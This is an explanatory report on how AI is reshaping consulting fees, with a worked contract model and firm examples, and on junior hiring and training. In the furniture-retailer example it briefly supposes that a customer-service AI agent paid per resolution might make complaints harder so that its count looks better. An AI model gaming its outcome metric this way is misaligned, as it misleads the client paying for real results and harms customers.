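The weight *a* sets how strongly pay depends on the result, and *b* does the same for inputs such as hours. Both are imperfect signals of the consultant's effort. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos measure the error in each signal by its variance, the average squared distance from the true value. The best split between the two weights is:

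weight on outcome / weight on inputs = variance of the cost signal / variance of the outcome signal

Suppose the reported hours typically miss the consultants' true effort by 3 points, and the measured result misses it by 6. The variances are 9 and 36, so the result should get a quarter as much weight as the hours. That gives the result a fifth of the combined weight and the hours four-fifths.

The noisier signal still gets some weight because errors in the two signals partly cancel out. The risk to the consultant is proportional to:

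*a*² × 36 + *b*² × 9

If the weights add up to 1, putting all the weight on hours gives a risk of 9, and an even split gives 11.25. The recommended split, with a weight of 0.8 on hours, gives 0.2² × 36 + 0.8² × 9 = 7.2, the lowest possible. Lower risk matters to the client too, because consultants who might lose money through bad luck will want a higher average fee.

Suppose the firm starts using AI internally and reported hours miss the true effort by 12 points. The cost variance rises from 9 to 144, so the ratio becomes 144/36, or 4. The best contract now puts four-fifths of the weight on the result and one-fifth on hours.

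But the result has not become any easier to measure, so the client simply has worse information than before. The model's response is to make less of the fee variable. The total weight should be:

*a* + *b* = *V* / (1 + *c* × combined variance)

Here *V* is the value of a unit of effort to the client, and *c* rises with the consultant's dislike of risk and with the cost of additional effort. The combined variance is the product of the two variances divided by their sum. If *V* is 1, a total of 1 would mean that the consultant's expected pay rises by one euro for every euro of value that additional effort creates. The table uses a *c* of 0.05.

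| Situation | Cost variance | Outcome variance | Ratio | Weight on outcome | Weight on inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| AI inside the firm | 144 | 36 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| AI inside the firm, results perfectly measured | 144 | 9 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| AI inside the firm, strategy advice | 144 | 900 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

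In the second row, the weight on hours drops almost to zero and the weight on the result roughly doubles, but the total falls from 0.74 to 0.41. Internal use of AI therefore supports a larger base fee with a moderate bonus for results, not a contract that pays for results alone.

### The limit on paying for results

The third row shows what better monitoring can achieve. Suppose 27 of the outcome variance of 36 comes from measurement, meaning errors in recording what happened, and 9 from attribution, meaning doubt about who or what caused it. An agent that logs everything could in principle remove all 27, but it cannot remove the 9.

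If food waste falls after the supermarket introduces its new ordering agent, for example, the logs may record every discarded salad, but they will not show how much of the fall came from the agent and how much from cooler weather or a new store manager. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that many engagements will end up with mixed contracts, rather than pass through them on the way to paying purely for results.

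This limit matters little when the attribution variance is 9 and the cost variance is 144. Results then carry 94% of the variable weight (144/153), so the contract is close to purely outcome-based apart from its base fee. Attribution matters much more in strategy work. In the last row of the table, uncertainty about what caused the results accounts for nearly all of an outcome variance of 900. The total weight is only 0.14, so the best contract is close to a flat retainer however well the client measures its profits.

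Companies can reduce doubt about what caused a saving by running a comparison. The supermarket could install the ordering agent in 20 of its 40 stores, chosen at random. Suppose each group discards €5 million of food a year, and waste then falls by 10% in the stores with the agent and by 6% in the others. The agent probably caused only the 4-point difference, worth €200,000 a year. If the supplier gets a fifth of the savings, its fee should be €40,000. Without the comparison stores, the chain might credit the agent with €500,000 and pay €100,000.

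Many projects do not allow such a test. A company that merges its two buying departments cannot see what would have happened if it had kept them separate. For work like this, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos advise firms to keep hybrid or access-based fees even if they can measure results precisely.

### What firms charge now

McKinsey is the most prominent example of the move towards pricing by results. Its UK managing partner, Michael Birshan, said in November 2025 that the firm was doing more performance-based work, and McKinsey disclosed that about a quarter of its global fees came from outcome-based pricing. Global managing partner Bob Sternfels later gave a higher figure, saying in a Harvard Business Review interview republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership that "about a third of our revenue comes from underwriting outcomes". City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey's business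 model and talent overhaul* also reported about a third, citing one unnamed person.

None of these statements explains what McKinsey counts. If a client signs a €10 million contract in which €2 million depends on results, the firm could count the full €10 million or only the €2 million. The rise from a quarter to a third could reflect real growth or a change in what the firm counts. In January 2026 McKinsey and Amazon Web Services set up the Amazon McKinsey Group, which charges by results for transformations worth more than $1 billion, according to 李.

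PwC is changing what it sells and how it charges. In March 2026 it launched PwC One, a platform on which AI does analytical work supervised by professionals. Its US chief executive, Paul Griggs, told the Financial Times that clients would be able to use some tax and consulting services directly, in some cases paying by subscription or by use. Another PwC leader said that "time's becoming less and less of relevance" in discussions about price, but the firm was still exploring alternatives.

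Technology suppliers have gone further. Palantir used to charge for custom projects. It now charges for software subscriptions and computing, and some of its contracts tie payments to results. Salesforce charges for its Agentforce agents by user licence, conversation or action. In June 2026 it added a customer service agent that it charges for only when the agent resolves the problem by itself, and not when the customer asks for a person.

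#### How common outcome fees are

Most providers have moved much less than McKinsey. 李 cites figures from TSIA, an association of technology services companies, showing that outcome-based fees averaged 3% of professional services revenue, with a median of zero. The billing company Orb studied 80 businesses that sell AI agents and found that 95% combined several kinds of charge, while 3.8% (about three companies) charged only for outcomes. TSIA also says most services firms are avoiding a direct move to pure outcome pricing, while hybrid pricing is becoming more common.

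Surveys of buyers seem to disagree:

- In HFS Research's survey of 304 large companies, 73% frequently paid by time and materials for work led by AI, although 72% were comfortable with outcome-based pricing and 82% preferred a hybrid.
- Among buyers of customer service, 76% were open to outcome-based pricing or a share of the gains, but only 5% had such a contract, according to HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort*.
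- A survey that HFS Research (2026) ran with the services company Movate found that 15% had already adopted outcome-based pricing for AI-led services, 23% subscriptions, and 16% each consumption-based and hybrid pricing.
- More than half of the buyers in Forrester's *Which Technology Service Providers Are Strategic To The Enterprise?* said they used outcome-based pricing.

These results can be compatible because they measure different things. Suppose half of all buyers have at least one outcome-based contract, but those contracts make up only 6% of their spending. If both halves spend the same amount, outcome-based fees would be 3% of the total. Survey respondents can also use their own definitions, so some might count a fixed fee paid when a system goes live as an "outcome". The revenue figures are a better guide to how much money depends on results, and they suggest that McKinsey is unusual.

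Firms also lack the records that outcome fees require. Thomas Lah, TSIA's executive director, recommends outcome fees only if a provider knows what the work costs to deliver, can agree with the client in advance what counts as finished, and knows what the client spends on the task today. Most providers fail these tests, 李 writes. Fewer than 10% record the client's starting position before a project begins. A consultant who promised to cut invoice costs by 20% but never measured the original cost could not later prove that the client owed the fee.

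### How well the evidence supports the model

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos say the match between their predictions and these firms' prices makes the model plausible but does not validate it. They chose companies that disclosed enough about their pricing to interpret, and they already knew how those companies charged when they interpreted the disclosures. Some of the examples also have simpler explanations. Palantir's subscriptions and computing charges are common in software, where a supplier can sell the same product again at little additional cost. Most of its usage data records how much clients use the product, not what they gain from it.

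A better test would follow many contracts over several years, as Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos propose. If they are right, hourly billing should decline most in services where consultants use AI heavily, and outcome fees should spread only where clients can tell who caused the result. It would count against the model if outcome fees spread just as quickly in strategy advice, where that is hard to tell.

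In the model, the consultant also dislikes risk and the client does not. That fits a small adviser working for a large bank, but it fits less well when McKinsey advises a mid-sized manufacturer, because McKinsey can spread its losses over many projects and the manufacturer cannot. If *c* were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the total weight for a firm using AI internally would be 0.87 instead of 0.41. This might help explain why a large firm can accept outcome fees that most providers avoid. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos also leave out reputation and repeat business, which can motivate a consultant even on a flat fee.

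Accenture has several links to the research. Confidential talks with three of its senior executives helped inspire the model's two dimensions, its products are among the examples, and it made a gift to Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford. The paper discloses these links and states that the gift was general support and that Accenture neither commissioned the work nor had any right to review it. The links don't affect the arithmetic, which follows from the stated assumptions. They matter more for the choice of examples and for the advice to sell subscriptions and software assets, which Accenture is already moving toward.

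### Objections from clients and regulators

#### Paying for the wrong result

Clients can object that the outcome they pay for is not the one they want. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the example of an online furniture retailer that pays $2 each time an AI agent resolves a customer's problem. Suppose the agent reports 10,000 resolutions in a month, for $20,000, but 1,500 of those customers contact the retailer again about the same problem. The retailer has paid about $2.35 for each of the 8,500 problems that stayed solved. It could refuse to pay for any case that reopens within 30 days, but it would also need to check that the agent did not make it harder for customers to complain.

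Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos acknowledge that once people know a measure sets the fee, they may work on the measure instead of the task, which makes the measure less reliable. Monitoring therefore removes less of the error in practice than in the formula. For example, a consultancy paid to cut stock could cut it so far that shelves are empty after the contract ends.

Some work has no suitable result to pay for. Forrester's *Outcome-Based Pricing In IT Sustainability Services* found that companies preparing their first sustainability report consistently preferred a fixed fee or a fixed period of work, because they were buying knowledge and readiness. In newer areas, such as measuring the emissions of software, both buyers and providers thought the standards were too immature for firm guarantees.

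#### Budgets and control

Outcome fees also make a client's costs harder to predict. If the supermarket agrees to pay a fifth of what a project saves and expects to save €5 million, it will budget €1 million. Savings of €10 million would double the bill, and the finance director might have to explain why a consultant earned €2 million for a few months' work. Capping the fee at, say, €1.2 million would prevent this but give the consultant no financial reason to look for savings beyond €6 million.

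The consultant may in turn want control over whatever affects its fee. If store managers ignore the new ordering system, the consultant loses money through no fault of its own, so it may ask for a say in how the stores use the system. 李 lists the client's willingness to give up some control as one condition for outcome pricing, and argues that contracts return to hourly billing when any condition is missing.

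Outcome fees can also delay the supplier's revenue. According to Deloitte (2026), under US accounting rules, a supplier of AI agents that promises a specified number of successful outcomes typically records revenue as those outcomes occur. A supplier that spends six months preparing an agent could therefore report little revenue from it until the agent starts to deliver those outcomes.

#### Auditors' independence

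Unlike strategy firms, accounting firms face a legal limit on fees that depend on results. US securities rules (Regulation S-X) no longer treat an auditor as independent if it provides any service to an audit client for such a fee, called a contingent fee. If a Big Four firm audited the supermarket and also earned a fifth of the savings from redesigning its warehouses, it would have a financial reason to accept an inflated figure for those savings when it checked the accounts.

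The firm could offer the same deal to a rival chain that it does not audit, but it would have to give up the contingent fee before becoming that chain's auditor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct also bars members from preparing tax returns for a contingent fee, whether or not they audit the client. Subscriptions and usage fees generally avoid these rules because they do not depend on what the work finds, so they may appeal more to a firm like PwC than a share of the savings.

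Auditor independence rules do not stop McKinsey, Accenture and the AI developers' new ventures from charging for results, because these firms do not audit their clients' accounts. The Big Four can charge for results only when advising companies they do not audit, so each large audit they win removes a potential client for outcome-based consulting.

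## What happens to junior consultants?

When a consulting fee is fixed or depends on results, a junior's hours are only a cost, and AI agents can now do much of the analysis that juniors used to do. Large firms therefore have a reason to hire fewer graduates. But slow growth and staff staying longer also reduce hiring, so a smaller intake does not by itself show that AI has replaced juniors.

### Headcount and layoffs

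Accenture cut thousands of jobs in 2025, but its headcount grew over the following year. People Matters' *Accenture lays off 11,419 in three months, spends $615m on severance* cites company filings showing that headcount fell from 791,000 to 779,000 in the three months to August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Julie Sweet said Accenture was "exiting" people it saw no way to retrain, but expected total headcount to rise in 2026. By August 2026 it had risen about 4.5%, to about 814,000, partly through acquisitions.

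PwC's headcount fell by 5,600 in the year to June 2025, and its global chair, Mohamed Kande, dropped a 2021 promise to add 100,000 staff by mid-2026, as The Irish Times' *PwC abandons headcount target as revenue growth slows* (2025) reports. Bloomberg's *PwC Reports Second Year of Slower Revenue Growth, Lags Peers* attributes part of the fall to PwC's withdrawal from several countries and business lines. PwC's US firm cut about 1,500 jobs in 2025 because unusually few people were leaving, according to Consulting.us' *PwC grows global revenue by 2.7% to $56.9 billion* (2025). Neither reason involves AI, though Kande also said that AI tools were making staff more productive.

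McKinsey publishes less, so the evidence comes from press reports. Its headcount had fallen from 45,000 to 40,000 by August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *McKinsey calls AI 'existential' as consulting's billable-hours model faces disruption* (2025). Bloomberg's *McKinsey Cuts About 200 Tech Jobs, Shifts More Roles to AI* (2025) reports that in November the firm cut about 200 technology jobs worldwide as it automated some positions with AI. Those jobs were about 0.5% of the firm. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that more cuts, in other functions, were possible over the next two years. PwC cited digitalisation when it cut 150 back-office jobs in the US, according to Resultsense (2025). The cuts most clearly linked to AI have so far fallen on support staff rather than consultants.

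A KPMG executive said in 2025 that AI would change "the shape, not the size" of the firm's workforce (PM Global, 2025). *Revealed* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 KPMG and Deloitte were offering redundancy packages above the legal minimum. AI may not be the reason, since firms that over-hired during the pandemic boom, which *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) calls a "sugar rush", may still be shrinking.

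### Graduate hiring

By mid-2025 the Big Four were reducing their graduate intakes and moving some jobs abroad (Macintyre, 2025, *Big four cut jobs for graduates as AI adds to consulting crisis*). That September, PwC's UK firm said it would cut 200 entry-level places (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). Later that year, two senior Big Four executives estimated that graduate recruitment at the large UK firms could halve within a year, partly for commercial reasons but largely because firms expected AI to do the work (Resultsense).

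PwC UK took on about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, "broadly consistent" with the year before, according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*. If the cut of 200 went ahead in full, the previous intake was about 1,500 and the fall was about 13%, not half. Marco Amitrano, who runs PwC UK, blames economic instability and low investment, denies that AI is reducing the number of young people firms hire, and expects hiring to recover.

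Paul Griggs, who runs the US firm, says, however, that it is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*. Both statements can be true. If a firm hires 200 data scientists in place of 200 trainee accountants, it still takes on 1,300 entry-level recruits, but accountancy graduates have lost 200 places.

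Broader surveys show weak demand, but explanations for it differ. In July 2026 UK employers advertised 8,383 graduate jobs across all industries, the fewest since 2016, and IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026) gives cost control as the main reason. A survey of 115 consultancies by the recruiter Manpower found that expected net hiring had dropped 42% in a year, and Colliander (2026), in *Konsultbranschen tvärbromsar* ("The consulting industry slams on the brakes"), reports that several people in the industry point to AI. Manpower subtracts the share of employers that plan to cut staff from the share that plan to add them, so the drop reflects firms' plans and does not mean that 42% fewer people will get jobs.

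Low attrition can cut hiring sharply even if AI has changed nothing. A firm with 10,000 staff that loses 20% of them a year has to hire 2,000 to stay the same size. If only 12% leave, it needs 1,200, which is 40% fewer. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that AI and the weak economy are slowing how quickly graduates move on after their training.

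### Counting agents

McKinsey also publicises its number of AI agents, which was about 12,000 in August 2025 and 25,000 by early 2026. Rival firms objected that the count does not measure success, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Arnold's *Consultants and AI* (2026). Newman, EY's global engineering chief, said EY instead tracks how agents affect productivity, quality and cost.

The objection is a good one, because an agent can be anything from a saved set of instructions for formatting slides to a system that runs a whole market study. A count also doesn't show how much each agent is used. One might handle 10,000 invoices a day while thousands of others are never opened. McKinsey's count works out at about 0.6 agents per employee, but it doesn't show how much of a junior's work those agents have taken over. Arnold, a blogger who writes about consulting firms, dismisses EY's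 answer as marketing too, and thinks the big number exists to start sales conversations.

### What a smaller firm has to earn

Hiring fewer juniors reduces staff per partner, one of the three terms in Maister's profit identity. If a firm halves it and keeps the same margin, fees per head must double to leave partners no worse off. The invented consultancy with 10 partners and 100 other staff made $1.32 million per partner. With 45 other staff and the same 30% margin, it has 5.5 people per partner and needs $800,000 a head instead of $400,000:

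30% × $800,000 × 5.5 = $1.32 million

Doubling fees per head means keeping all $44 million in fees with half the people. The constant margin is also a demanding assumption, because it requires costs to stay at $30.8 million after 55 people have left. If each of the 55 cost $150,000 a year and the firm spends $2 million on AI to replace them, costs fall to about $24.6 million.

| Case | Fees | Margin | Fees per head | Profit per partner |
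|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 people | $44.0m | 30% | $400,000 | $1.32m |
| 55 people, same margin | $44.0m | 30% | $800,000 | $1.32m |
| 55 people, lower costs | $44.0m | 44% | $800,000 | $1.95m |
| 55 people, lower costs, fees down 14% | $37.8m | 35% | $686,000 | $1.32m |
| 55 people, lower costs, fees down 20% | $35.2m | 30% | $640,000 | $1.07m |

Partners do very well if clients keep paying the old fees, but lose money if clients negotiate a discount of more than about 14%. Partners who expect clients to ask for a larger discount gain nothing by shrinking the firm first, unless they would have to cut their fees anyway.

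### Obelisks, hourglasses and boxes

In the Harvard Business Review article *AI Is Changing the Structure of Consulting Firms*, Duncan, Anderson and Saviano (2025) propose that the pyramid will give way to an "obelisk" with fewer layers and smaller teams. They describe three roles. On the supermarket's sales problem, an early-career "AI facilitator" would connect the agents to the sales records and run the analysis. An experienced "engagement architect" would decide whether the rival's shop explains the fall in visits, and turn the answer into a plan. A "client leader", who may have advised the directors for years, would take the plan to them.

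Their examples are mostly small firms. Monevate advises on pricing without a layer of analysts, and SIB uses agents to search invoices and contracts for savings. Former Big Four partners launched Unity Advisory with $300 million of private capital, and it staffs projects with small teams of senior consultants. Duncan and Anderson lead an AI-based consultancy, Disruptive Edge, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They and Saviano, a former EY partner, acknowledge that there is no long-term evidence for the model yet. They also expect large firms to resist it, because pay and promotion there depend on managing big teams.

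An obelisk has fewer people to catch mistakes. In a pyramid, a report passes an analyst, a consultant, a manager and a partner before the client sees it. Duncan and colleagues accept that small teams will need new ways to decide who is accountable. The invented citations in Deloitte's reports suggest that catching mistakes is a serious problem even for a firm with all its layers.

Resultsense describes two other shapes. In the "hourglass", AI automates routine mid-level tasks, so firms have fewer mid-level staff. The "box", which the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal favours, has about as many senior staff as juniors. Graduates would find fewer entry-level jobs in an obelisk, whereas in an hourglass they could still get a first job but would have fewer mid-level jobs to be promoted into.

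### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on which layer is shrinking covers all kinds of work, not only consulting. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in 2025) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the beta scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment across these groups since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

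Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the less exposed jobs, the shortfall is:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The same measure was 15% in July 2025. But employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. In a firm, this pattern would look more like the obelisk than the hourglass.

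The effect on young workers also seems to depend on how people use AI. Their employment declined in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

#### Interest rates and over-hiring

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, so companies may have cut hiring because borrowing became more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points. The adjustment is helpful but not decisive, because the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods.

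Critics also point to over-hiring in the pandemic, when demand for office workers boomed. The most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain by late 2022, and the other 17 or so left exposed jobs worse off relative to the least exposed than before the boom. The results also change little when technology firms, which over-hired most visibly, are excluded.

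Adjusting for education weakens the result more. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the adjustment halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, if language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

Government surveys also show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes much of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. Consultancies are outside those industries, so the payroll data may be a better guide to professional services than to the economy as a whole.

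#### Earlier recessions

The newest study makes the recent fall among young workers look less specific to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used public data instead of one company's payroll records. It measured how far young workers had fallen behind in exposed industries compared with other industries, after subtracting any such change among older workers. The relative fall was about 16% from 2022 to the end of 2025. The same calculation for past downturns, using today's exposure scores, gave falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession.

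Young people in office jobs therefore lost about as much ground in recessions that had nothing to do with language models. In those recessions, however, exposed industries shed workers of all ages, whereas this time employment of older workers held up. A separate survey, which runs to September 2026, shows a relative fall of about 12%, but a different method of averaging reduces it to 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Meng and Chen conclude that young people's access to exposed jobs has probably weakened, but that the decline cannot be attributed to AI using public data.

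Studies of individual employers give better evidence of whether AI is the cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites one in which firms that adopted AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring fewer juniors. But firms that already planned to hire fewer graduates may be more likely to adopt AI, which could explain some of the decline. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career jobs linked to adoption.

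### Work as training

Junior consultants and auditors learn by doing the work that AI now does. In an article about KPMG's graduates, Emexmag describes years of testing samples, checking invoices and building the same model for dozens of clients, and calls this repetitive work "the curriculum, not just the output." KPMG estimates that AI now handles the routine analysis and cross-checking that used to take six hours of a junior's eight-hour day. Even if the real figure is three hours, that is a large part of the apprenticeship.

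The lost practice matters because somebody has to check the agents' work. A consultant who has matched invoices by hand for forty suppliers knows to look for unannounced changes in pack size, which a recruit who has only read an agent's summaries may miss. The novices who built a circular model with AI's help similarly never noticed the flaw.

Clients used to pay for this training without meaning to, because firms billed them for the juniors' routine hours. Once agents do that work, the firm itself has to pay for the juniors' practice. If a junior costs €75,000 a year and spends one day in five on exercises that no client pays for, the firm pays €15,000 a year per junior, or €1.5 million for a hundred juniors.

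Each firm is also tempted to let its competitors pay for training. It can hire fewer juniors and recruit experienced people from other firms, which works until those firms do the same. Ward-Brennan explains that the Big Four have a reason to keep training people who will leave, because some of them rise through other companies and become clients.

#### Tomorrow's partners

A shortage of partners would take years to appear. If the invented consultancy's 10 partners each serve for 20 years, it needs a new one every two years. If one recruit in ten makes partner, it has to hire five people a year. If it hires only 2.5 a year on average, it will produce a partner every four years, and the partnership will eventually shrink to five. Because recruits take twelve years to make partner, the shortage would not appear until the late 2030s.

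The firm could instead promote one recruit in five. TBPN Digest argues that McKinsey's weak point is finding talent, since it uses the gruelling junior years to spot future leaders. If ability follows a bell curve and the firm always promotes the best, the average new partner would drop from about the 96th percentile of recruits to the 92nd. More careful hiring could make up for this. KPMG's US firm took about 2,200 summer interns from more than 42,000 applicants in 2025, according to *KPMG US New Intern Program Focused Less on Technical Skills*. But it is hard to tell from an application how someone will handle an angry finance director.

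### What firms are trying

Ward-Brennan found in September 2026 that all four big accounting firms had recently overhauled their graduate training or were doing so. KPMG has disclosed the most detail. It built TaxSIM with a company called Centaurian, and juniors use it to practise on AI-generated client situations. In *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Rema Serafi, who leads KPMG's US tax practice, says TaxSIM simulates experience that might have taken four years to acquire. KPMG also trains staff in a routine called "Think, Prompt, Check", so that they form a view before they ask the model and test its answer afterwards.

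Another approach is to teach juniors to supervise AI. KPMG is training recruits to run teams of agents and present the results in strategy meetings, though Briefly's *KPMG wants junior consultants to ditch the grunt work* reports that this was still at an early stage. KPMG says the junior role becomes "an apprenticeship in directing and evaluating AI". Its staff have far to go. The firm and the University of Texas at Austin analyzed 1.4 million exchanges between KPMG professionals and AI, and found that only 5% led to what Serafi called meaningful outcomes.

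Some firms want juniors to spend more time near experienced colleagues. To rebuild a sense of connection, PwC has cut the number of US offices that take entry-level consultants from 72 to 13. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-effekten på konsultbolag* ("The AI effect on consultancies"), reports that consultancies are considering more office days for juniors as AI takes over routine work. Seniors can pass on unwritten knowledge only if they have time to talk, and AI has given many of them more drafts to review.

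There is little evidence that any of this works. Serafi's figure of four years is an estimate from the executive responsible for the product. IADS's *Why some junior employees work well with AI* cites a June 2026 warning from Boston Consulting Group that wide use of AI can erode judgement unless firms build deliberate practice into the work. That is an argument for such programmes, but it doesn't show that they work. A firm could test them properly and cheaply by randomly assigning half its recruits to do their first analyses by hand or in a simulator, then giving all recruits the same flawed AI report a year later and counting the errors they find.

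### Senior work sooner

Firms often describe the change as good for juniors. Fortune (2023) reported that KPMG's new graduates were doing tax work it had previously reserved for staff with three years' experience, and that PwC's juniors were spending more time pitching to clients and less preparing documents for meetings. Korn Ferry, a recruitment and consulting firm, calls the hopeful version a "fat pyramid", in which juniors contribute at a higher level earlier if they get enough support.

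If a second-year consultant with agents can do a manager's analysis, hiring juniors becomes more attractive because they cost less than managers. Trials of chatbots give this some support, since weaker consultants gained most on short tasks. Meng and Chen also cite research that links adopting Microsoft's Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

Junior consultants who do senior work may still lack senior judgement, though. Fast promotion also makes partners' jobs harder, since a partner who oversees ten ambitious second-years has more to check than one who oversees three managers. Emma, a second-year at the invented consultancy, might take only a week to produce a convincing plan to merge the supermarket's buying departments, but the partner would still have to find out whether she had considered that one buying director will lose their job.

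KPMG could now check its claim against its own records. Its 2023 graduates have about three years' experience, so the firm could compare how often reviewers correct their work and how clients rate them with the same figures for graduates who did the routine work by hand.
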